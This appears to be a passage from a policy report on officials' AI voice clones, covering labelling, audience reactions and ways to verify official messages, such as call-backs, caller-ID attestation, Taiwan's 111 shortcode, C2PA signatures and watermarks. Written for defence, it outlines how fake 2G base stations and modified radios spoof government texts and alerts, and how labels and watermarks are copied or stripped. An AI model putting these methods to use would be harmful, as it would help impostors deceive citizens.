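| Officials forget one in ten, every forgery carries a copied label | 0 | 67 | 0% |

The result in the second row is better than the software's 66% when officials used no clones, because the software has fewer human recordings to misjudge. Careful listeners without software gain less. At the detection rates from the Fraunhofer game, an unlabelled message that sounds fake to them would have about a 31% chance of being forged, compared with 13% if nobody used labels.

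Labelling becomes moderately less useful when officials forget to label some clones. A press office that labels nine clones in ten still triples the value of a warning. Forgers who copy the label do far more damage, because the broadcaster misses the forgeries that carry it and may also take the label as a sign of good faith. If half of the forgeries carried the label, a labelled message would have an 11% chance of being forged, about the same as a message picked at random.

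Whether impostors would copy labels is uncertain. Copying a label is easy, and Farid has pointed out that impostors already tick a box claiming permission to use a voice. But a caller pretending to be a minister who has never used a clone would be foolish to announce one. Impostors have more reason to copy labels as more officials use labelled clones, because listeners come to expect the announcement. Regular honest labelling therefore makes labels more useful to citizens but also more attractive to impostors, and no wording can produce the first effect without the second.

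People have little reason to doubt a label that says only "AI-generated", because few speakers gain by falsely claiming that their voice is artificial. They can't trust the words "used with permission" on the Fannie Mae advertisement in the same way, because a forger could add them too.

### Does an unlabelled voice seem more genuine?

People may take a missing label as a sign that a voice is real. Someone who has heard that AI voices must carry a label, and then hears the governor's voice without one, could reasonably conclude that the governor is speaking. The calculation was based on the assumption that people ignore a missing label or treat it with suspicion.

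Psychologists have found this effect with news headlines and call it the implied truth effect. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and two colleagues published an experiment in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines and would consider sharing only 16.1% of those. But they would consider sharing 36.2% of the false headlines that had no stamp, apparently because they took the missing stamp to mean that someone had checked the story.

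The stamps still helped with the headlines they covered. Their overall value depends on how many falsehoods go unstamped, and this problem is much worse with voice clones, because only the authorised clones are labelled and a sensible impostor would leave every forgery unlabelled. All the reassurance from a missing label would benefit the impostor. However, "AI-generated" is a milder warning than "FALSE", so its absence may reassure people less. An experiment on cloned voices could measure this by telling half of the listeners that the law requires labels and then playing everyone an unlabelled forgery.

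Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people would have shared 26.9% of the unstamped false ones, and the implied truth effect disappeared because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. The equivalent for official messages would be a mark of authenticity that impostors cannot copy, on everything an office issues, including human recordings.

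An AI label also makes true messages less believable. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. If a city labels an announcement of a hiring hall as using a cloned voice, a few residents will probably doubt that the event exists.

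### What disclosure costs the speaker

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured how people judge a campaign that openly uses AI to contact them. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign that took a different position on the issue and wanted to talk to them, through a human campaigner for half of the participants and an AI chatbot for the other half. The researchers separately varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or to persuade.

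The table shows how answers on seven-point scales changed when the contact was a chatbot.

| Judgment | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Will avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Outreach threatens freedom to choose | +0.19 | +0.27 |
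| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Every change except those in the last row was statistically significant. Those in the first two rows were about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, a moderate effect. Using AI lowered the campaign's acceptability score about as much as openly trying to change people's minds, which lowered it by 0.50 in the United States and 0.57 in Britain.

Willingness to take part did not change, perhaps because few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway. A press office that counted only how many people stayed on the line might therefore conclude that disclosure had done no harm, and miss the damage to its reputation.

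The British participants penalised AI more when the campaign was meant only to inform them, on three of the six measures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people approach information with a more open mind, so the use of AI can reduce their goodwill more. If that holds for governments, the penalty may be larger for the most defensible official clones, which announce services and job fairs.

Participants in the experiment read descriptions of chatbots, but did not hear a cloned voice or speak to a machine. The campaign always opposed the participant's position on an issue they cared about, and people might penalise their own side less. People might also react better to a clone of a familiar mayor, since a named person answers for it, or worse, since copying a voice may seem more deceptive than using a chatbot. Every participant knew whether the contact was human, so the study shows how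 people react to AI use they know about, but not how they would react if they discovered it later.

Studies of advertisements have found similar drawbacks. In the American political consultants' study, disclaimers caused mistrust. New York University researchers tested labels modelled on those that Florida and Michigan require, and reported in 2024 that viewers thought less of the candidate who ran a labelled attack advertisement.

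A politician who hides a clone seems to risk less. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, who strongly disapproved of campaigns that used AI to deceive. Yet in the third study, with 4,451 participants, parties that did so did not become significantly less popular with their supporters, their opponents or independents. Instead, support rose for strict regulation of AI, including a ban on developing it.

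The two papers suggest that American voters penalise a campaign for disclosing its use of AI, but only slightly for being caught hiding it. The comparison is loose because one experiment used the Republican and Democratic parties, about which people already have firm opinions, while the other used an unnamed campaign, about which they could have none. Even so, the papers give campaigns no electoral reason to label a clone. Legal penalties could provide one, but the American rules mostly exempt authorised clones, and the size of any European fine for a public body depends on that body's own government.

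Speakers with the best reasons for using a voice clone have the least to lose by disclosing it. Wexton's explanation was the most moving part of her speech, and Khan's caption reminded his supporters that he was in jail. A politician who uses a clone to seem fluent, or to give the impression of having rung 50,000 voters in person, loses that benefit by labelling it. Politicians will therefore tend to label harmless clones voluntarily but not misleading ones.

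### A spoken notice or small print

An office that must label a clone but would rather people didn't notice can put the label where few will look. The Fannie Mae disclaimer was in small text at the bottom of the picture, although it described only the sound. Blind viewers and people listening from another room could not have seen it, and a copy of the soundtrack sent as a voice message would not have included it.

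Europe's June 2026 code of practice on labelling is stricter about placement, though the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes it as voluntary. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that a video label must be unobstructed and must reappear after advertising breaks. The code suggests placing it in the top right corner. Tests found that labels with clear text worked better than icons alone. Audio without pictures must start with a spoken disclaimer in plain language, and live or long recordings must repeat it.

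The code still has a gap on cloned voices. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it calls for an audible disclaimer where a visual one is not possible. A video in which only the voice is synthetic could therefore apparently comply with just an icon. The AI Act separately requires labels to meet accessibility rules, which should help blind viewers, but a sighted person listening to the television while cooking would miss the icon.

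A spoken notice at the start of a call reaches everyone who hears the message from the beginning, whether or not they can read. It stays in the recording when people forward it, though someone can trim it out in seconds. Repeating the notice at the end makes trimming harder. Voicemail can cut off a notice given only at the start, because an automated message that begins playing during the greeting loses its first few words. Deaf people who read a transcript need the notice in the text too.

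The choice of voice also matters, because if the clone introduces itself, listeners recognise the mayor before they learn that he isn't there. A different voice could speak first, in the language of the call, and say, "The next message uses a computer copy of the mayor's voice. He does not speak Yiddish." That would take about six seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. Adams had dismissed this kind of introduction as too odd to make.

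## How can an official message be verified without trusting the voice?

Impostors can copy a label, and software that detects synthetic speech can't tell an authorised clone from a forgery. To check who sent a message, citizens need other evidence, which can come from a second conversation, the network that carried the message, or data attached to a file.

### Ringing back, code words and lists

The simplest check is to hang up, ring the office on a number from an unconnected source, such as a water bill, and ask whether it made the call. Security specialists call this out-of-band verification. An impostor doesn't control the call the recipient places, so he would have to compromise both channels at once, as Xavier explains. He recounts a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which every other participant in a video meeting was a deepfake, and the victim authorised transfers of about $25.6 million.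 Each familiar face may have felt like a separate confirmation, but they all came through one channel, which the fraudsters controlled.

A confirmed call-back proves that someone at the office accepts the message as the office's own. It fails if the recipient uses a number given in the message. It can also fail on some landlines, where the original call stays open until the caller hangs up, so an impostor can stay on the line and play a dialling tone. Using a different phone avoids this.

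The office must also know what it has sent. Indian voters who went to party offices to ask about cloned calls found staff as puzzled as they were. Offices may also be unable to answer everyone who checks. Kramer's calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. If one in ten recipients of an official campaign that size rang back, and each conversation took two minutes, staff would need about 32 hours to answer them all. A recorded message on the office's usual number, listing the calls it has made that day, would remove most of that work.

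Code words are better suited to small groups, such as a family or a minister and her foreign counterparts. The recipient should ask the caller for the word, because a recipient who says it first may be giving it to an impostor. If they later doubt a call on which the word was used, both sides should replace it. The foreign ministers who received messages in Rubio's voice could have asked for a word arranged through their embassies, though they would have needed a live conversation rather than a voicemail.

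Governments can also publish a list of things that officials will never ask for by phone, such as passwords or gift cards. A rule that no official will ever ring to tell you not to vote would have exposed the New Hampshire calls, however good the imitation was. Such a list can only show that a message is false, and it misses forgeries that break none of its rules, such as an invitation to a fake hiring hall or a fake evacuation order. Like the American tax agency's old advice on scam calls, the list works only while it has no exceptions.

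### What a phone company vouches for

American phone companies are supposed to authenticate caller ID before a call reaches the recipient, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. eCFR's *Caller ID authentication*, the federal rule, required most companies to use it on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a small data record containing the calling number, the company's name and a grade called an attestation. It signs the record with a private key that only it should hold, and the company at the receiving end checks the signature with the matching public key.

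According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, the grades have these meanings:

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, knows its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call onto the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
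| C | It doesn't know who made the call, for example because the call came from abroad |

An A grade applies to the phone number, not the speaker. A call from the city's own line gets the same grade whether the mayor, a clerk or a clone is speaking, so an authorised clone does not weaken the check. But the grade can't show whether the mayor approved the words.

Companies also award grades wrongly. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the calls in the forged Biden voice, relying on its customer's own assurance that it was entitled to the numbers, so the calls carried a signed statement that the former party chair's number was genuine. The FCC cites an estimate by Numeracle, a firm that sells caller-identification services, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. It also cites the American Bankers Association, which examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large companies and found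 that more than half had an A or a B. Both organisations want stricter rules, but the Lingo case shows that companies do award grades wrongly.

Many calls arrive with no signature. TransNexus, which sells the software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8% of the calls its customers received were signed, the highest share it has recorded and up from 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Signatures travel only on internet-based networks, and TNS (2025), another vendor, describes how older circuits drop them. In the August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-grade calls and 3.2% of all calls. An A-grade call is therefore half as likely to be a robocall as the average call, which helps a company decide what to block but is far from proof for the person answering.

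Even a perfectly run system would pass some impostors. NCLC (2026), an American consumer-law group, points out that callers can rent numbers temporarily. TNS gives the example of SIM boxes, which hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls through them. In both cases the caller may have a right to use the number, so a fraudulent call can correctly receive an A.

The FCC proposed in October 2025 that phone companies should show a verified caller name if they tell the recipient that a call has an A grade. In May 2026 it proposed writing the grades into its own rules and specifying what companies must check before awarding one. In its *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), STI-GA, the industry body that oversees the system, supported the aim of keeping it reliable. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the commission voted on 19 November to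 bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers. A name on the screen would help citizens more than a grade, since they can look for "City of Springfield", but it would also make a wrongly awarded A more dangerous.

### One short number for every government text

Taiwan began a trial of a single number, 111, for government text messages in October 2023. Taipei Times (2023) reported that President Tsai Ing-wen advised people to be wary of any supposed government text from another number. Phone companies reserve 111, and only approved public bodies can send from it. FTV News' *Government launches '111' text messaging platform* (2023) reported that Audrey Tang, the digital minister, said at the launch that scammers could not impersonate the number. The state power company, Taipower, told its customers that 111 "cannot be faked".

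By November 2024 people were reporting texts from 111 that linked to non-government websites. Cofacts' *短號碼簡訊被詐騙集團破解了*, a crowd-sourced fact-check, quotes the digital ministry's reply that nobody had hacked the platform, and suggests that the senders had used fake base stations, which are portable transmitters that pose as 2G phone masts. 2G doesn't require a mast to prove its identity to the phone, so a phone that connects to a fake one will display a text from any number the sender chooses. Police later broke up a ring in southern Taiwan that had sent "111" messages this way, a legislator said in Taipei Times (2025).

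Since June 2025, genuine messages from the government's 111 shortcode have begun with the last three digits of the recipient's own phone number and the name of the agency, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *111 Government-Exclusive Shortcode Messages Further Upgraded to Include the Last Three Digits*. A fake base station can imitate 111, but it usually reaches nearby phones without learning their numbers. If its operator guessed the same three digits for 10,000 phones, about ten recipients would see the right ones. Scammers with a stolen list of numbers know the digits but can't send from 111 through the ordinary network. The digits therefore work as a weak code word, because impostors rarely have both the recipient's number and a way to imitate 111.

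Since September 2023, Taiwan has also required manufacturers to sell new phone models with 2G messages switched off. Apple was due to finish making this change through software updates by the end of 2025. Some older phones can't be updated and remain exposed, and their owners are more likely to be poorer or older.

More than 500 agencies and state companies had sent over 60 million texts through the 111 platform when the ministry announced the change. The newer rules in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *政府 111專屬短碼簡訊平臺管理及使用說明* tell agencies to disable an employee's account as soon as that person leaves, since a former employee who still had a password could send messages from the genuine number. The 111 number also does not cover other channels. Taipei Times (2025) reported that criminals were moving to messaging apps and social media. According to Taiwan's National Immigration Agency, Taipei's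 vehicle licensing office has warned of fake texts that lead to copies of official websites.

Singapore registers the sender names shown on text messages. Texts from unregistered names arrive marked "Likely-SCAM", and since July 2024 most government agencies have used a single name, gov.sg. The register covers only ordinary texts, not iMessage or Google Messages, so in November 2025 the government ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on those services from posing as gov.sg. Recipients see both kinds of message in the same inbox and can't be expected to know the difference.

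### Emergency alerts

In the United States, officials must digitally sign each emergency alert they send through a federal system, so the system can check which agency issued it. But phone masts broadcast the alert without the signature to every handset in range, and the handsets display it without checking who issued it.

In *This Is Your President Calling* (2019), computer scientists at the University of Colorado Boulder and their colleagues used a commercially available radio and modified open-source software to make phones on 4G networks display a fake presidential alert, the one kind that users could not switch off. They estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium, with a 90% success rate. As a remedy, they discussed having phones check a digital signature on each alert, which would require the government, phone companies and handset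 makers to act together. An attacker has to be near the victims, so faking an alert across a whole state would be very hard.

A signature can show that a message came from an official source, but not that the message is true. On 13 January 2018, a Hawaii state employee used the official alert system to send a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system. A signature would not have helped, because the alert did come from the state. An aide who misused a mayor's voice clone would cause the same problem.

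### Signed files

A provenance record ties a file to whoever issued it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Suppose a ministry wants to publish an audio message. Its software first computes a fingerprint of the file, known as a hash. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the time and whether AI generated the voice, and signs the record with the ministry's private key:

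signature = Sign(private key, record containing the hash)

The file carries the record, the signature and a certificate, in which a trusted company confirms that the matching public key belongs to the ministry. A listener's software recomputes the hash from the audio and compares it with the one in the record. Then it runs the check:

Verify(public key, record, signature) = valid or invalid

Verification software checks the file against its signed record and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted companies. If everything matches, the listener knows that somebody with the ministry's key signed exactly this file. The record can also state that the voice is synthetic, so it can show both how the audio was made and who issued it. It can't show that the minister approved the script, unless the ministry gives its key only to people who have checked for that approval.

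Forgers can also obtain certificates in their own names, so a clip might carry a valid signature from "Springfield Media Services" and fool people who look only for a tick.

The greater weakness is that the record is stored alongside the sound, not in it. A phone call transmits only sound, so the record never reaches the person who answers. Recording a loudspeaker creates a new file without the record, and many websites discard the data when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. A missing record is therefore no sign of forgery, because most genuine clips will have lost theirs too.

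The White House considered cryptographically verifying its releases. According to New America's *Byting Back*, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for standards that would "make it easy for Americans to know" that government communications are authentic. Arati Prabhakar, then the president's science adviser, told a conference covered by Fortune (2023) that every citizen should be able to tell whether government images and videos are authentic. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan said in Business Insider's *The White House wants to 'cryptographically verify' videos of Joe Biden* (2024) that a way to verify White House releases was "in the works". TechSpot's *White House seeks to cryptographically verify Biden videos to mitigate deepfake risks* reported that officials had given no details.

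The White House does not appear to have launched the scheme, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Buchanan's example, as CyberTalk quotes it, was a video of the president on the White House website. Visitors to that site already have good evidence of who published the video. A signature is more useful on copies that circulate elsewhere, but those copies are the most likely to lose it.

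### Marks inside the sound and the light

Watermarks solve part of that problem because they are in the audio itself. A cloning company adds a pattern too faint to hear, which its detector can find later, often even after ordinary compression. European law now requires developers to make synthetic audio detectable in this or a similar way. But a watermark from a commercial service shows only that the service generated the speech, so a press office and an impostor using the same service would produce messages with the same mark.

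A government could instead put its own watermark in official messages, containing an identifier that leads to the published text. Forgers would then want to add that watermark to fake messages, perhaps by copying it from a genuine one, as well as remove the watermarks that commercial services put in cloned speech. Designers have to defend against both. *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) reports that none of the schemes it tested survived every distortion. Phone lines are a hard test because they cut off high and very low frequencies, and forgers who use open-source tools can produce speech without a watermark.

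*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025), by Hadleigh Schwartz and colleagues, describes a device for verifying videos of speeches given in person. It shines a flickering light near the speaker. Cameras record the flicker, but people don't notice it. The light carries a protected summary of the speaker's identity and facial movements, so if anybody later changes the face or lips in a video, the picture will no longer match the light. The system caught every falsified video in the researchers' tests.

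This protects every spectator's recording, even if the spectator has never heard of the system, and only the organiser has to act. But it protects pictures, not audio clips. It also requires the official to be in the room, whereas a cloned message can be made without them.

### Ukraine's synthetic spokesperson

On 1 May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a digital figure who presents consular news. "Shi" is the Ukrainian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The ministry modelled her on Rosalie Nombre, a singer and reality-television contestant, who agreed to let it use her voice and likeness without payment, according to the press release quoted by Kyiv Post. The ministry says that Nombre and Shi are separate persons and that only Shi speaks for the consular service. It told the Guardian that "real people" write and verify Shi's statements, according to Panorama.am's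 *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024).

Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA launches AI to inform on consular issues* (2024) reports how Ukraine's foreign ministry says people can recognise its genuine videos. Each video has a QR code that links to the text of its statement on the ministry's official page. The ministry does not consider a video reliable if the code is missing or leads to any other website.

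The design is good because no step depends on how Shi looks or sounds. If viewers follow the code, a forger gains nothing from a perfect copy of her. The ministry also said from the start that she is synthetic, so it has no false impression to protect. She does not imitate an officeholder, so nobody can mistake her for a diplomat making a personal promise.

After scanning the code, viewers also have to compare the page's text with what they heard and check the site's address. A forger could copy a real code from an old video onto a new one. The code would open a real page on the ministry's site, but its text wouldn't match the new video. A forger could also link to an imitation of the site.

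People watching on a phone can't use its camera to scan a code on its own screen, although many phones can read a code from a screenshot. According to Babel, the ministry also planned to use Shi on television and radio in a crisis, and radio listeners would have no code to scan. A spoken instruction, such as "read this statement on the ministry's consular page", would serve them better. Verification also depends on the official page staying online. In January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites, including the foreign ministry's.

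### Do people use the checks?

There is little evidence on how often the public uses these methods to check official messages. Agencies have sent 60 million texts through 111, but that figure doesn't show how many recipients look at the three digits. Older research on websites is discouraging.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter and three colleagues studied a check very like Taiwan's. Some banks showed each customer a picture the customer had chosen, which a fake website would not have. When the researchers removed the picture, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts typed their passwords anyway. People are bad at noticing that something is missing, which is what they would have to do to spot a fake 111 text without the digits.

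Chrome used to show a company's verified legal name beside the address of some websites. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Google researchers reported that removing the name for a large group of users barely changed how those users behaved. Browsers have since displayed the name less prominently.

In a 2023 experiment by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues with 595 people in the United States and Britain, seeing a file's history made participants trust deceptive images and videos less. It also made them doubt honest ones if the history was incomplete or the signature invalid. Many genuine files will have incomplete records, so signing official messages could make some people doubt them more.

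Checks that work without the citizen's help deserve the most effort. Switching off 2G messages at the factory and blocking spoofed numbers on the phone network both protect people who have never heard of a fake base station. Where citizens have to check for themselves, officials can make it easier by using one method consistently. Somebody who has seen the same short code on every clinic reminder for three years has a reasonable chance of noticing a different one.

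### An evacuation order in a cloned voice

In a hypothetical river town with 20,000 households, the mayor openly uses a clone of his voice. At 9 pm, forecasters expect a flood by midnight. The town phones every household with an evacuation order in the cloned voice, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. It also sends an emergency alert to mobile phones and posts a signed video with a link to the written order. At 9.40 pm, somebody posts a forged clip in the same voice saying that the danger has passed.

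A resident who has only a landline may see the city's number when the call arrives, but the digital signature that authenticates it may have been lost on an older circuit. He can still check the message by calling the city's information line, printed on his water bill, and listening to a recording of the order. That takes two minutes, provided the city recorded it before the calls went out and has enough lines. Federal rules require phone companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block government emergency numbers, which helps the original call reach him.

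A woman who reads only Vietnamese gets the call in her own language, but American emergency alerts normally come in English or Spanish. In January 2025 the FCC adopted ready-made alerts in 13 languages besides English, including Vietnamese, though it gave phone companies years to introduce them. She most needs the recorded line, and she won't be able to follow a recording that opens with a long English menu. The city can use any voice for the recording, but it should give each language its own number or announce the choice of languages first.

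Her nephew sees the forged clip when a friend forwards it in a messaging app. The app would have discarded any record attached to the file, so he can't conclude anything from its absence. He can't rely on the voice either, and any label on the clip may have been copied. He can compare the clip with the alert on his phone and the city's website, where the instruction is still to leave.

The table shows how each method would serve residents that night. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

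| Method | Is it quick enough? | Does it work without a smartphone? | Does it work in other languages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing a recorded city line | Yes, if the lines can take the calls | Yes | If the city records them |
| Signed caller ID | Immediate, but the resident may see nothing | Sometimes; older lines drop it | Yes |
| Text from a known short code | Yes | On basic mobiles, not most landlines | If the city translates the text |
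| Emergency alert | Yes | On many basic mobiles, not landlines | In a few |
| Signed video | Only if the app displays the record | No | If the app does |
| Link or QR code to the written order | About a minute | No | If the city translates the page |
| Code word | Only among people who already share one | Yes | Yes |

Residents don't need the same certainty for every message. Let C be the cost of a needless night away from home, L the loss from staying in a flooded house, and p the probability that the order is genuine. Leaving costs C whether the order is genuine or not, and staying costs L if it is genuine, so a resident should leave if

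p × L > C

If staying home in a flood is 50 times as bad as a needless night away, residents should leave whenever an evacuation order has more than a 2% chance of being genuine. The figure of 50 is invented and probably too low. Residents can leave first, then ring the city from the road while a passenger checks the route, since a forger might send them towards the water.

The calculation reverses for an all-clear, because a resident who believes a forged one and goes home risks L to save C, so he should be at least 98% sure that an all-clear is genuine before he acts on it. The city could therefore announce in every evacuation order that it will cancel the order only on the recorded line and by emergency alert, never by a call or clip in the mayor's voice.
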